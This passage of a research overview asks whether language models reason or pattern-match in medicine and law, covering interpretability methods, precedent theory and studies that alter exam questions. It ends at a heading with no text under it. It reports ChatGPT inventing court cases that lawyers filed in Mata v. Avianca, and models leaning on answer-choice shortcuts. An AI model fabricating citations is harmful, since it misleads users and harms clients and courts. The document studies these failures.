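# Do Language Models Reason in Medicine and Law? Testing for Pattern Matching and Fabricated Citations

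## Medical answers, legal citations and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text a user types in. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them about symptoms, contracts and lawsuits. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe the models' accuracy on US medical licensing-style exam questions as human-like. An exam score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Researchers study this from outside, by altering the questions and checking the sources a model cites, and from inside, by examining the numbers it computes as it produces an answer.

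Two systems can get the same score on a medical exam but reach their answers differently. For example, a question might describe a man with sudden "tearing" chest pain that spreads to his back, and with a different blood pressure in each arm. The answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One system might work from the findings: a tear would explain the pain, and could also explain the uneven pressures by narrowing the branch that feeds one arm. The other might rely on the word "tearing" alone, because it was trained on thousands of practice questions where that word appears next to "aortic dissection". Exam writers tend to use the textbook word, so both systems answer correctly.

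Then a real patient arrives who says only that his chest hurts and his upper back aches. His blood pressures still differ, so the system that works from findings flags a possible dissection. The phrase-matching system, without the phrase it relies on, diagnoses a heart attack, which is far more common. Drugs that doctors give against clots in a heart attack can worsen bleeding from a torn aorta. The two systems are equally good for patients who describe their symptoms in textbook language, and the hospital could not have predicted this error from the exam score.

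Knowing how a model reached an answer also matters for fixing its errors. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends an unsafe drug. It may have ignored an allergy in the patient's notes, or it may have learned a false association in training. The fix depends on the cause, even though the recommendation is the same.

A lawyer's client runs a similar risk, because a system that picks earlier court decisions by their wording can return one that resembles the client's dispute but depended on a fact missing from it, or one that a higher court has since rejected. It can also return a decision that doesn't exist.

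### Terms from medicine and law

A *differential diagnosis* is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. The doctor narrows the list with further questions and tests. For the man with chest pain, it would include a dissection, a heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs.

Most tests of medical models skip that narrowing and use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most familiar, MedQA, which has 12,723 English questions from medical board exams. The best method it tested answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, a figure now only of historical interest. One MedQA question, reprinted in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023), describes an unconscious 18-year-old who smells of alcohol. It says that alcohol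 has left his liver cells with too much of a molecule called NADH, and asks which reaction this favours. The answer is the conversion of oxaloacetate to malate, because that reaction uses up NADH. A model could work that out, or it could guess if "ethanol" and "malate" appeared together often enough in its training text.

In law, a *precedent* is an earlier court decision that later courts must take into account as law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* stresses that this duty is strong in countries such as England and the United States, where a lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. The binding part is the *holding*, the ruling on the disputed point of law, which judges rarely label. In one famous case, a person fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and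 the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. A reader has to work out from the whole judgment whether that ruling covers drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone. A later court may also *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a fact that matters.

*Overruling* is more drastic. A court with the power to do so declares an earlier decision wrong and ends its authority. The Congressional Research Service gives a US example from 2018, when the Supreme Court in *Janus* overruled *Abood*, a 1977 decision on the union fees that public employees could be required to pay. Four decades of legal writing treat *Abood* as good law, and a model trained on that writing may well do the same.

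Lawyers identify a decision by a citation with a rigid format. The table shows the parts of a real citation, which Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* uses as its example, and of an invented one.

| Part | Real case | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | United States v. Legault | Varghese v. China South Airlines Ltd |
| Volume | 323 | 925 |
| Reporter (the series of books that prints the decisions) | F. Supp. 2d, for federal trial courts | F.3d, for federal appeals courts |
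| First page | 217 | 1339 |
| Court | D. Mass., the federal trial court in Massachusetts | 11th Cir., the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit |
| Year | 2004 | 2019 |

(Citations to the Supreme Court's own reporter leave the court out, since the reporter's name already identifies it.)

ChatGPT produced the Varghese case for lawyers suing the airline Avianca. They led their argument with it, and when the judge asked for the decision, they filed what looked like an excerpt. The Southern District of New York (2023) found that six of the cases they had submitted appeared to be bogus, as did the quotations and citations inside them. Judge Castel (2023) later wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the other side spends time and money exposing such a fake, the court loses time too, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. A *fabricated citation* refers to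 a case or paper that doesn't exist. An *unsupported citation* refers to a real source that doesn't say what the writer cites it for, so looking up the volume and page won't expose it.

### How a model produces text

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The patient has a fever and a stiff", the token "neck" would get a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. The probability the model gives to a whole passage is the product of these steps:

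$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\cdots P(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

This procedure does not check whether a case exists. A model can produce "925 F.3d 1339" because each piece is likely to follow the pieces before it.

Developers train a model on text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called *weights* or parameters, to improve its predictions. Nobody writes the rules the model uses to calculate its probabilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that the strategies a model learns this way are inscrutable even to the company that trained it.

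The weights stay fixed while the model answers. What changes with each text is the *activations*, the numbers that the model computes from it. Every token starts as a list of numbers (a vector), which then passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, say from "penicillin" to "allergy" later in the sentence, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer $l$ is

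$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. At the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The final position is especially important because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last has access to the whole text.

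The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A 300-token case description therefore gives researchers about 39 million numbers to examine, even counting only the state of the stream after each layer.

### Reading the activations

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*. Suppose researchers have 1,000 case descriptions, half of them emergencies. They run each through the model, save the vector of activations at one layer, and train a classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total separates emergencies from routine cases in descriptions not used in training, urgency is *decodable* from the activations.

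The model may not use this information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model relies on what the probe finds. The model *uses* information, in the sense meant here, if changing that information changes the answer in the expected way. The probe may also have learned the task on its own instead of reading off something the model had already computed. One check is to train the probe again on randomly assigned labels and see how well it does on them.

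Researchers often report a probe's success as an *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a probe might give two emergency patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three routine patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an emergency with a routine case, and the emergency has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC measures only the ranking. If a hospital treated every score above 0.5 as an emergency, this probe would miss one of the two emergencies, raise one false alarm and be right about three of the five patients.

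A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no concept named in advance. It deals with an awkward fact about activations, which is that a single number in the vector usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned set. Training minimises

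$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed vector and $c$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second punishes switching on too many features, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. On the notes of a patient with heart failure, in an illustration by Metzger and colleagues, the active features might include "interstitial edema" (fluid in the tissue of the lungs) and "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

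People choose those names by looking at the texts that activate a feature and deciding what the texts have in common. Metzger and colleagues point out that doctors could disagree about a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", with one calling it a heart attack and another calling it unstable angina.

### Following the steps

Features at one layer show what a model represents there, but not how it got from one concept to the next. To study those steps, researchers use a *transcoder*, a sparse replacement for one of the model's MLPs. It takes the same input as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, using features that a person can try to interpret. For example, if an MLP adds information about Texas after the model processes "Dallas", the transcoder might contain a feature that responds to Dallas and writes "Texas" into the residual stream.

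A transcoder only roughly reproduces the MLPs it replaces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can write to several layers. After they excluded easy prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

Researchers can use transcoders to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Each line's weight is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Full graphs can have millions of lines even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically to a tenth of the features and other nodes. The pruned graphs explain about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

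*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skips Texas is also active, so an answer can come from intermediate steps and a direct association at the same time. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph describes the stand-in, so it remains a hypothesis about the real model until someone tests it by intervening on that model.

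### Changing the activations

*Activation patching* is one way to intervene. Researchers write two prompts that differ only in whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. They run the model on the prompt with the allergy and save its activations. Then they run it on the other prompt, replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and let the model compute the rest as usual. If the recommendation switches from amoxicillin, a penicillin, to another antibiotic, the saved activations carried information that the model uses. Repeating this at each layer and token shows where the allergy affects the recommendation.

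In *steering*, which needs no second run, researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream, or hold a feature at a chosen strength, and see how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction was enough to make a model write negative text. Lindsey and colleagues tested their Dallas graph in a similar way. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence for an intermediate step than the graph alone. Interventions can also mislead. Crude ones, such as setting activations to zero or adding noise, can push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

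### Open and closed models

All these methods need access to a model's weights, or at least to the activations computed from them. With a *closed* model, outsiders can only send text and get text back. Companies keep many of the most widely used models closed, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, so what is known about its internals comes mainly from its maker's own research. Anyone can download the weights of an *open* model and study how it works inside, and most independent research uses open models.

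Model size also limits this research. A sparse autoencoder covers a single layer, so each layer of interest needs its own, and the amount of training grows with the number of layers. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes free software for drawing attribution graphs that supported models of about one, two and four billion parameters. The reviewers found many of the mechanisms reported for Haiku in small models too, but the small models' behaviour was often less interesting to study. Medical researchers have also had to use relatively small models. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues, 2025) looked for knowledge of side effects in a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Most of the internal evidence on medicine and law comes from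 open models of roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most patients and lawyers consult. Those larger models may well carry out steps that are missing in the small ones, and may not use the same shortcuts.

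## What would count as reasoning from symptoms or understanding a precedent

In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish between reasoning outcome, the conclusion a system reaches, and reasoning behaviour, how it reaches that conclusion. They find that most research measures only the outcome. Legal researchers encountered the same problem more than thirty years ago with neural networks far simpler than language models.

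### Good predictions from an incomplete rule

In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit that covers the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. To qualify, a claimant must be married to the patient, have reached pension age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid four of their last five contributions, not be absent from the UK and have no more than £3,000 in capital. The sixth condition is that they live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or more than 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient. Bench-Capon trained small neural networks on 2,400 invented claimants. The networks decided about 99% of new claims correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

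Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and got much the same result. In the training cases, rejected claimants failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network could ignore two conditions and still reject almost everyone it should. To test for this, Steging and colleagues wrote cases in which five conditions held and only the remaining one, age or distance, decided the claim. The networks were right on 50% to 53% of these, about what guessing would give.

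Training on 50,000 claimants instead of 2,400 raised those scores only to between 60% and 67%. Scores rose far more when every rejected claimant in the larger training set failed exactly one condition. The simplest network then got 98.5% on age and 97.2% on distance.

The same researchers then tested a real body of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of those cases were right on roughly 96% to 98% of the full set. One requirement for liability is that the wrongful act can be attributed to the person, for example because they were at fault. In cases where only this requirement failed, however, the largest network still found a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. Only 16 of the 1,024 cases are of this kind, so a network can get all of them wrong and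 lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.

These networks were tiny and worked from tidy lists of facts, so their error rates can't be used to predict a language model's. But researchers can test a language model the same way, by varying one element of the rule while holding the rest fixed and checking whether the answer depends on it.

### Four criteria

That idea and three others turn "does it reason?" into questions that an experiment can answer.

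| Criterion | In a diagnosis | With a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes when a relevant fact changes | A penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin | Without a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff's claim is weaker |
| The answer holds when an irrelevant detail changes | The patient's surname makes no difference | The name of the defendant's company makes no difference |
| The model represents an intermediate concept and uses it | "Bacterial infection" connects the findings to the drug | "Duty of confidence" connects the agreement to the ruling |
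| Performance carries over to unfamiliar combinations of facts | One patient has two common illnesses at once | A familiar defence meets a familiar claim for the first time |

To test whether a system responds to relevant facts, researchers use a *contrast pair*, two texts that are alike except for one medically or legally relevant fact. A system can pass this test by matching keywords. For example, if only one patient in a pair has a penicillin allergy, a system that avoids amoxicillin whenever the notes contain the words "penicillin allergy" will answer both cases correctly. But it will also avoid amoxicillin when the notes mention only a sister's penicillin allergy.

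Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the sister's allergy, catches that error. But a system that ignores its input, for example by prescribing the same drug to everyone, would pass this test. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that depends on the case. A patient's job rarely matters when diagnosing a sore throat, but it matters when diagnosing a chronic cough if the job involved asbestos.

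The two tests are more informative together. *Judge AI* (2026) reports on a judging experiment that varied the precedent and how sympathetic a party seemed. Only the precedent affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT and of the students who took part. This is the desired result, but a system that copied the outcome of whatever earlier decision it was given would produce it too.

To rule out copying of this kind, researchers have to find an intermediate concept inside the model and change it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a model's features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the model's suggested next question changed. Such a result is strong evidence about one prompt, but it doesn't show that the concept will determine the model's output on the next one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research on a model with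 a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones. Other mechanisms, which responded to whether the premises were believable, could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

A negative result is weaker evidence still. When researchers suppressed a part of the small model GPT-2 that copies a name from earlier in the sentence, other parts in later layers did the copying instead. So if a researcher switches off a "bacterial infection" feature and the prescription stays the same, the model may not have used the concept, or it may represent the concept in several places. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation fallacy" for concluding from one idle circuit that a model lacks understanding. They concede that their evidence comes from relatively small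 models. It shows that circuits of the right kind can form in those models, but not whether a much larger model has formed one for a given disease.

Unfamiliar combinations make it harder for a model to answer from memory, since it may have seen the exam question, or one very like it, in training. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) therefore uses software to generate new puzzles about witnesses. Suppose Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and Charlie says Bob is lying. If one believes every witness whom no credible witness calls a liar, then the train is late, because Charlie discredits Bob and Alice can be believed. The chains ran to 25 witnesses and more, with names and statements drawn at random.

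Seven models from 2024 often failed, some even on short puzzles. GPT-4o-mini got 54% of the simple chains of witnesses right, while always answering "yes" would have scored 52%. In a harder version, where several chains attack the same statement, the correct answer was "no" for 91% of the puzzles, so a model could get that score by always answering "no".

A model can score fairly well on new combinations and still have a gap in its reasoning. In the Dutch experiment, the networks handled hundreds of cases they had never seen while largely ignoring one of the law's requirements. A model may also fail on new combinations because it lacks knowledge. If it has never learned how two drugs interact, it can't work out what happens when a patient takes both, however well it reasons.

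### When recognising a pattern is good medicine

Doctors match patterns too. According to dual-process accounts, they reach a diagnosis in two ways. The fast way is to recognise the illness from its resemblance to earlier cases, often within seconds and without being able to list the steps. The slow way is to work through a differential diagnosis. Experienced doctors use both, and tend to recognise typical cases and slow down when something doesn't fit. Slow analysis can also go wrong, since a doctor can reason carefully from a wrong assumption.

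A dermatologist who sees a strip of painful blisters on one side of the chest diagnoses shingles at once, usually correctly, and working through a long list of alternatives would add little. The dermatologist may be *pattern matching*, which here means going directly from surface cues to an answer, with no intermediate concept that affects the result.

Now suppose the blisters stop exactly at the edge of an adhesive dressing that the patient put on two days ago. A good dermatologist would drop the diagnosis of shingles and suspect a reaction to the adhesive. Pattern matching is a fault when a finding like this can't override it, or when the cue comes from how people write about a disease rather than from the disease itself, like the word "tearing" in an exam question about aortic dissection. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from outside medicine. Researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether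 film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in favourable or unfavourable reviews. Swapping one actor's name for another's often reversed the verdict.

The use of a shortcut is not enough reason to dismiss an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. Neither is sufficient alone, but together they give 95. A word association might play a similar part in a diagnosis, narrowing the options while other pathways check them against the findings. Researchers could test this with a case in which a familiar phrase points to one disease and the other findings point to a different one.

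### Precedent as a balance of factors

Researchers have a more exact standard for law, which grew out of two programs that generate arguments about trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a business keeps confidential. HYPO, from the 1980s, describes cases by features that can vary in degree, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff had told. Its successor CATO, from the 1990s, uses *legal factors*, recurring fact patterns that each favour one side and are either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 factors, thirteen for each side.

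CATO builds an argument in three moves. One side cites the earlier case it won that shares the most factors with the new one. The other side points to a relevant difference, or cites a case at least as similar that went the other way. The first side then tries to explain the difference away. Prakken points out in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that the programs generated debates between good lawyers and did not compute a winner.

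The philosopher John Horty wanted to know when a precedent settles the matter. His work is close to the view in *Do precedents create rules?*, which holds that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. In Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, the two researchers develop this into a precise model, in which a court must reach a decision consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons. Prakken proves that, as long as the earlier decisions don't contradict one another, this comes down to a simple check. Let $R$ be the factors that the earlier court relied on for the winner, and $C$ the factors that favoured the loser. In the new case, let $W$ be the factors favouring the side that won before, and $L$ the factors favouring the side that lost. The precedent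 forces the same result if

$$R \subseteq W \quad\text{and}\quad L \subseteq C$$

In words, the new case has everything the earlier court relied on, and the losing side has nothing new to say.

Suppose a court finds for the plaintiff because the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4), although anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart (F16). So $R$ is {F4} and $C$ is {F16}. A court that must follow this decision later hears four cases.

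| Factors in the new case | Does the precedent force a win for the plaintiff? |
|---|---|
| F4 only: an agreement, and a product that reveals nothing | Yes, because the defence is weaker than before |
| F4, F16 and F6: the plaintiff also took security measures | Yes, because the claim is stronger than before |
| F6 and F16: security measures but no agreement | No, because the reason for the earlier decision is missing |
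| F4, F16 and F25: the defendant actually took the product apart and learned the secret that way | No, because the defence has a factor that the earlier court never weighed |

Zhang and Ashley use the difference between F16 and F25 to explain what a probe for CATO's factors should detect. The difference is easy to miss in a text because both factors concern reverse engineering, but they bear on different legal questions. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) places F16 under whether the information was valuable, and F25 under whether the defendant used improper means and whether the defendant used the plaintiff's information at all. A defendant who worked out the secret from a product on sale has an argument that the earlier defendant did not.

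A court that is free to distinguish the precedent is still limited in the reasons it can give. To find for the defendant, it has to rely on F25, alone or together with F16. If it relies only on F16, the fact that the product could be reverse-engineered, it ranks F16 above F4 and contradicts the earlier decision. If it finds for the plaintiff again, it ranks F4 above F16 and F25 combined, and the next defendant who took a product apart can't use that fact to avoid liability.

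Whether a precedent binds a later case can depend on which reasons the first court gave. Suppose the plaintiff in the original case had also taken security measures, but the court said that the agreement alone was enough. Under what Horty calls the reason model, the decision binds later cases with an agreement and no security measures. It doesn't bind them under his result model, which counts every fact in the winner's favour as part of the reason.

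A lawyer can argue from a precedent even when it isn't binding. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define when a difference between two cases is serious. Suppose the defendant in the precedent signed a confidentiality agreement, and the new defendant didn't but knew that the information was confidential (factor F21). The plaintiff can play down the missing agreement, because both facts support the existence of a confidential relationship. Without such a substitute, the difference is serious. When the researchers gave six language models the factors as a list, all six found every difference between two cases, which only requires comparing the lists. The researchers also asked which differences were serious, and provided a chart of how the factors relate to broader legal questions. The best model got 34% of these problems completely right.

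Factors are a simplification. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely if ever name them, so an analyst has to extract them from the judgment, and it is partly the analyst's choice whether to treat a set of facts as one factor or three. For the same reason, the number of factors on each side should not decide a case. A useful test would set one strong factor against several weak ones, because a model that merely counts reasons will fail it. Critics of Horty's approach add that later courts often reinterpret an earlier court's reason, which makes the constraint looser than the formula implies.

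Researchers also disagree about the role of intermediate concepts such as "confidential relationship". Some versions of the theory let them affect which cases a precedent binds, which can change the result. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, argues that they should help explain a decision but not constrain it. A model that moved straight from basic factors to the correct ruling would fail the intermediate-concept criterion even though it did what one respectable theory requires. When a model applies a precedent, evidence that it uses such a concept shows more about how it reached its answer than about whether the law permits that answer.

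### Three properties of a citation

A lawyer also has to cite the source of the law. In a good citation, the source exists, the details are right, and the source supports the claim. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, 518 So. 2d 130 (Ala. Civ. App. 1987), which Bench-Capon discusses, is a real case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that the recipe was not a trade secret because others could easily duplicate it. The court replied that this evidence could not defeat the claim by itself and had to be weighed with everything else.

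A legal database can confirm that the case exists, and comparing the volume, page, court and year with the database entry would catch a misprint such as 581 for 518. Checking whether the case supports a claim requires reading the opinion. *Mason* supports the claim that a recipe can be a trade secret even though a competitor could copy it. It doesn't support the claim that ease of copying is irrelevant, because the court said to weigh it. A brief that cited *Mason* to show that an easily copied recipe can't be a trade secret would contradict the ruling, even if every detail of the citation were correct.

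A language model can be good at legal doctrine and bad at citations, or the reverse. The principle in *Mason* appears in many judgments and textbooks in different wordings, and a model that has absorbed it could correctly answer a series of contrast pairs about recipes. But the citation to volume 518, page 130 can't be derived from the facts of the case by any legal principle. A model that didn't learn the citation in training and can't look it up will produce something in the right format. So a model can state the rule correctly but attach an invented Alabama decision to it, or reproduce a much-copied citation perfectly but misdescribe what the court decided. An invented case is therefore good evidence that a model is unsafe to rely on for sources, but poor evidence about whether it understands the rule.

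### Do connected features amount to understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that met all four criteria for a disease would understand that disease. Queloz and Beckmann think it could. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from features, connections and circuits that mirror the relevant structure of the subject. The case must activate them correctly, and they must control the answer. Such understanding comes in degrees and covers only a certain task and range of cases. The preeclampsia result, for example, would justify trust only in that type of diagnosis.

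The philosophers and scientists they call deflationists reject such talk. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them and returns probabilities, and deflationists think "pattern matching" describes this process well enough. They could add that the model learns its feature for preeclampsia from text about preeclampsia. The feature's connection to "visual disturbances", a common symptom, might be one more correlation between words, a step removed from the prompt.

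Queloz and Beckmann answer with the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The mathematical description is equally true of a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one, so it can't help her. A record of past success helps only if the past cases resemble this one, and she can't judge that without knowing the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to distinguish pattern matching that follows the causes of disease from pattern matching that follows wording. A deflationist who makes this distinction, and trusts the model only when it follows causes, has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

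This argument strongly supports the distinction, but gives less support for using the word "understanding." Someone who believes that understanding an illness requires some contact with sick people, which no amount of text can replace, can accept every finding about a model's circuits and still call the result reliability. That disagreement would not change which tests the doctor runs.

Abilities that go together in people can separate in a model, which is a harder problem for the claim that models understand. Mancoridis and colleagues, whose work Queloz and Beckmann discuss, asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it did so correctly. It then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" and, when asked, correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the relevant circuitry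 may have been present but idle, or active but outweighed, and that observers can't distinguish these cases from behaviour alone. The reply is fair, but it also means that a model's fluent explanation of a doctrine is weak evidence that the same knowledge will guide its next answer. A lawyer who gets a correct explanation of why nondisclosure agreements matter still has to check whether the model detects a missing one.

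## Altered clinical questions and written explanations

Researchers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers by altering a medical question and comparing the answers, or by asking the model to explain its answer and checking the explanation. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, so both also work on closed models.

### Removing the answer choices

A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer along with the wrong ones. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) measured how much models depend on seeing these choices. They gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions from MedQA and two similar collections, first with the choices and then without them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers by whether they matched the official ones. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Each model lost about 24 to 40 percentage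 points, and the two that Google had trained specially for medicine lost the most. A veterinarian who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 49, so grading errors probably don't explain the drop.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the choices, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one. That is a reasonable conclusion about the exam, but it doesn't show that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model knows the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guesses at random among four choices on the rest. Its multiple-choice score would be

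$$0.509 + 0.491 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.632$$

Lucky guesses would then account for about 12 of the 31 points. If the model could also rule out two of the four choices whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score about 75%. It might rule them out by comparing each disease with the patient's findings, as doctors do when they narrow a differential diagnosis, or by noticing that an option is oddly worded, and the score would be the same.

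The open-ended version is also a harder task. People find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it, and some exam questions hardly make sense without their choices. One question in the study asks for "the true statement" about a lower milk tooth, which has many correct answers when no choices are given. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't give doctors the open-ended questions, so we don't know whether doctors' scores would drop as much as the models' did.

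The models may also have seen the questions in training, since these exams are widely available online. To estimate how often, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The strongest models rebuilt about 25% of the hidden questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9.3%. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they couldn't. If the scores came mainly from memorised questions, accuracy on the questions they couldn't rebuild should have been far lower.

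This test measures memory only roughly. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive answer choices, and it may have seen a question that it can't rebuild. Easy questions may also be easier to rebuild, which would produce a gap without memorisation. But the gap doubled to 14.5 points when the models had to answer without choices, so familiarity with the questions may matter more in that format.

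### Removing the question

The opposite test shows the model the answer choices without the question. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *PersianMedQA*, tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions from Iranian medical exams. The model picked the right option 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%, which the researchers attributed to the wording of the options. Those that mention "informed consent" or "patient autonomy" tend to be right, and an option to withhold information from the patient is easy to dismiss without knowing the case.

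The shortcut is real but limited. The same model answered about 82% of the Persian questions correctly when it could read them, so most of its score must depend on the question in some way. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a related check, in which researchers pair each question with the options from a different one. A system that reads the question should then score no better than chance. If it keeps choosing the option that was correct for the other question, it is relying on the options.

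*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) changed only wrong options in 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replacing them with irrelevant options from other questions. When the models had only the text of the questions, without the images, accuracy fell for all of them, even though irrelevant options should be easier to rule out. The models seem to have relied on the original set of options.

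The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". With the image missing, "Unknown" could have been a sensible answer, but accuracy rose by about five to eight points, as though the models had ruled it out and chosen among the other options. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in open-ended accuracy, because the change made the task easier or gave the models a reasonable way to decline. However, these questions lacked information, and a model may behave differently when it has everything it needs.

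### Replacing the correct answer

The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes how Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the rest unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them. A system that works out the diagnosis should find that it isn't listed, while one that looks for the most familiar match will pick a wrong disease.

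PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* reports that the study tested six models and required all of them to write out their reasoning. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that, out of 68 questions, DeepSeek's model gave six fewer correct answers after the change and Meta's Llama gave 26 fewer. The Decoder's headline is too sweeping given how much the models' results differed, and all six models are now old.

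The new option also adds a task, because the model has to reject every disease on the list instead of stopping once it recognises the right one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) includes the same substitution in a collection of more than 38,000 questions, and describes it as a test of whether a model can abstain. A model might work out the missing diagnosis and still pick a listed disease, because exams nearly always include the answer. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question without options. If the model then names the missing diagnosis, its error came from the format rather than a gap in medical knowledge.

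### Lost recall or faulty reasoning

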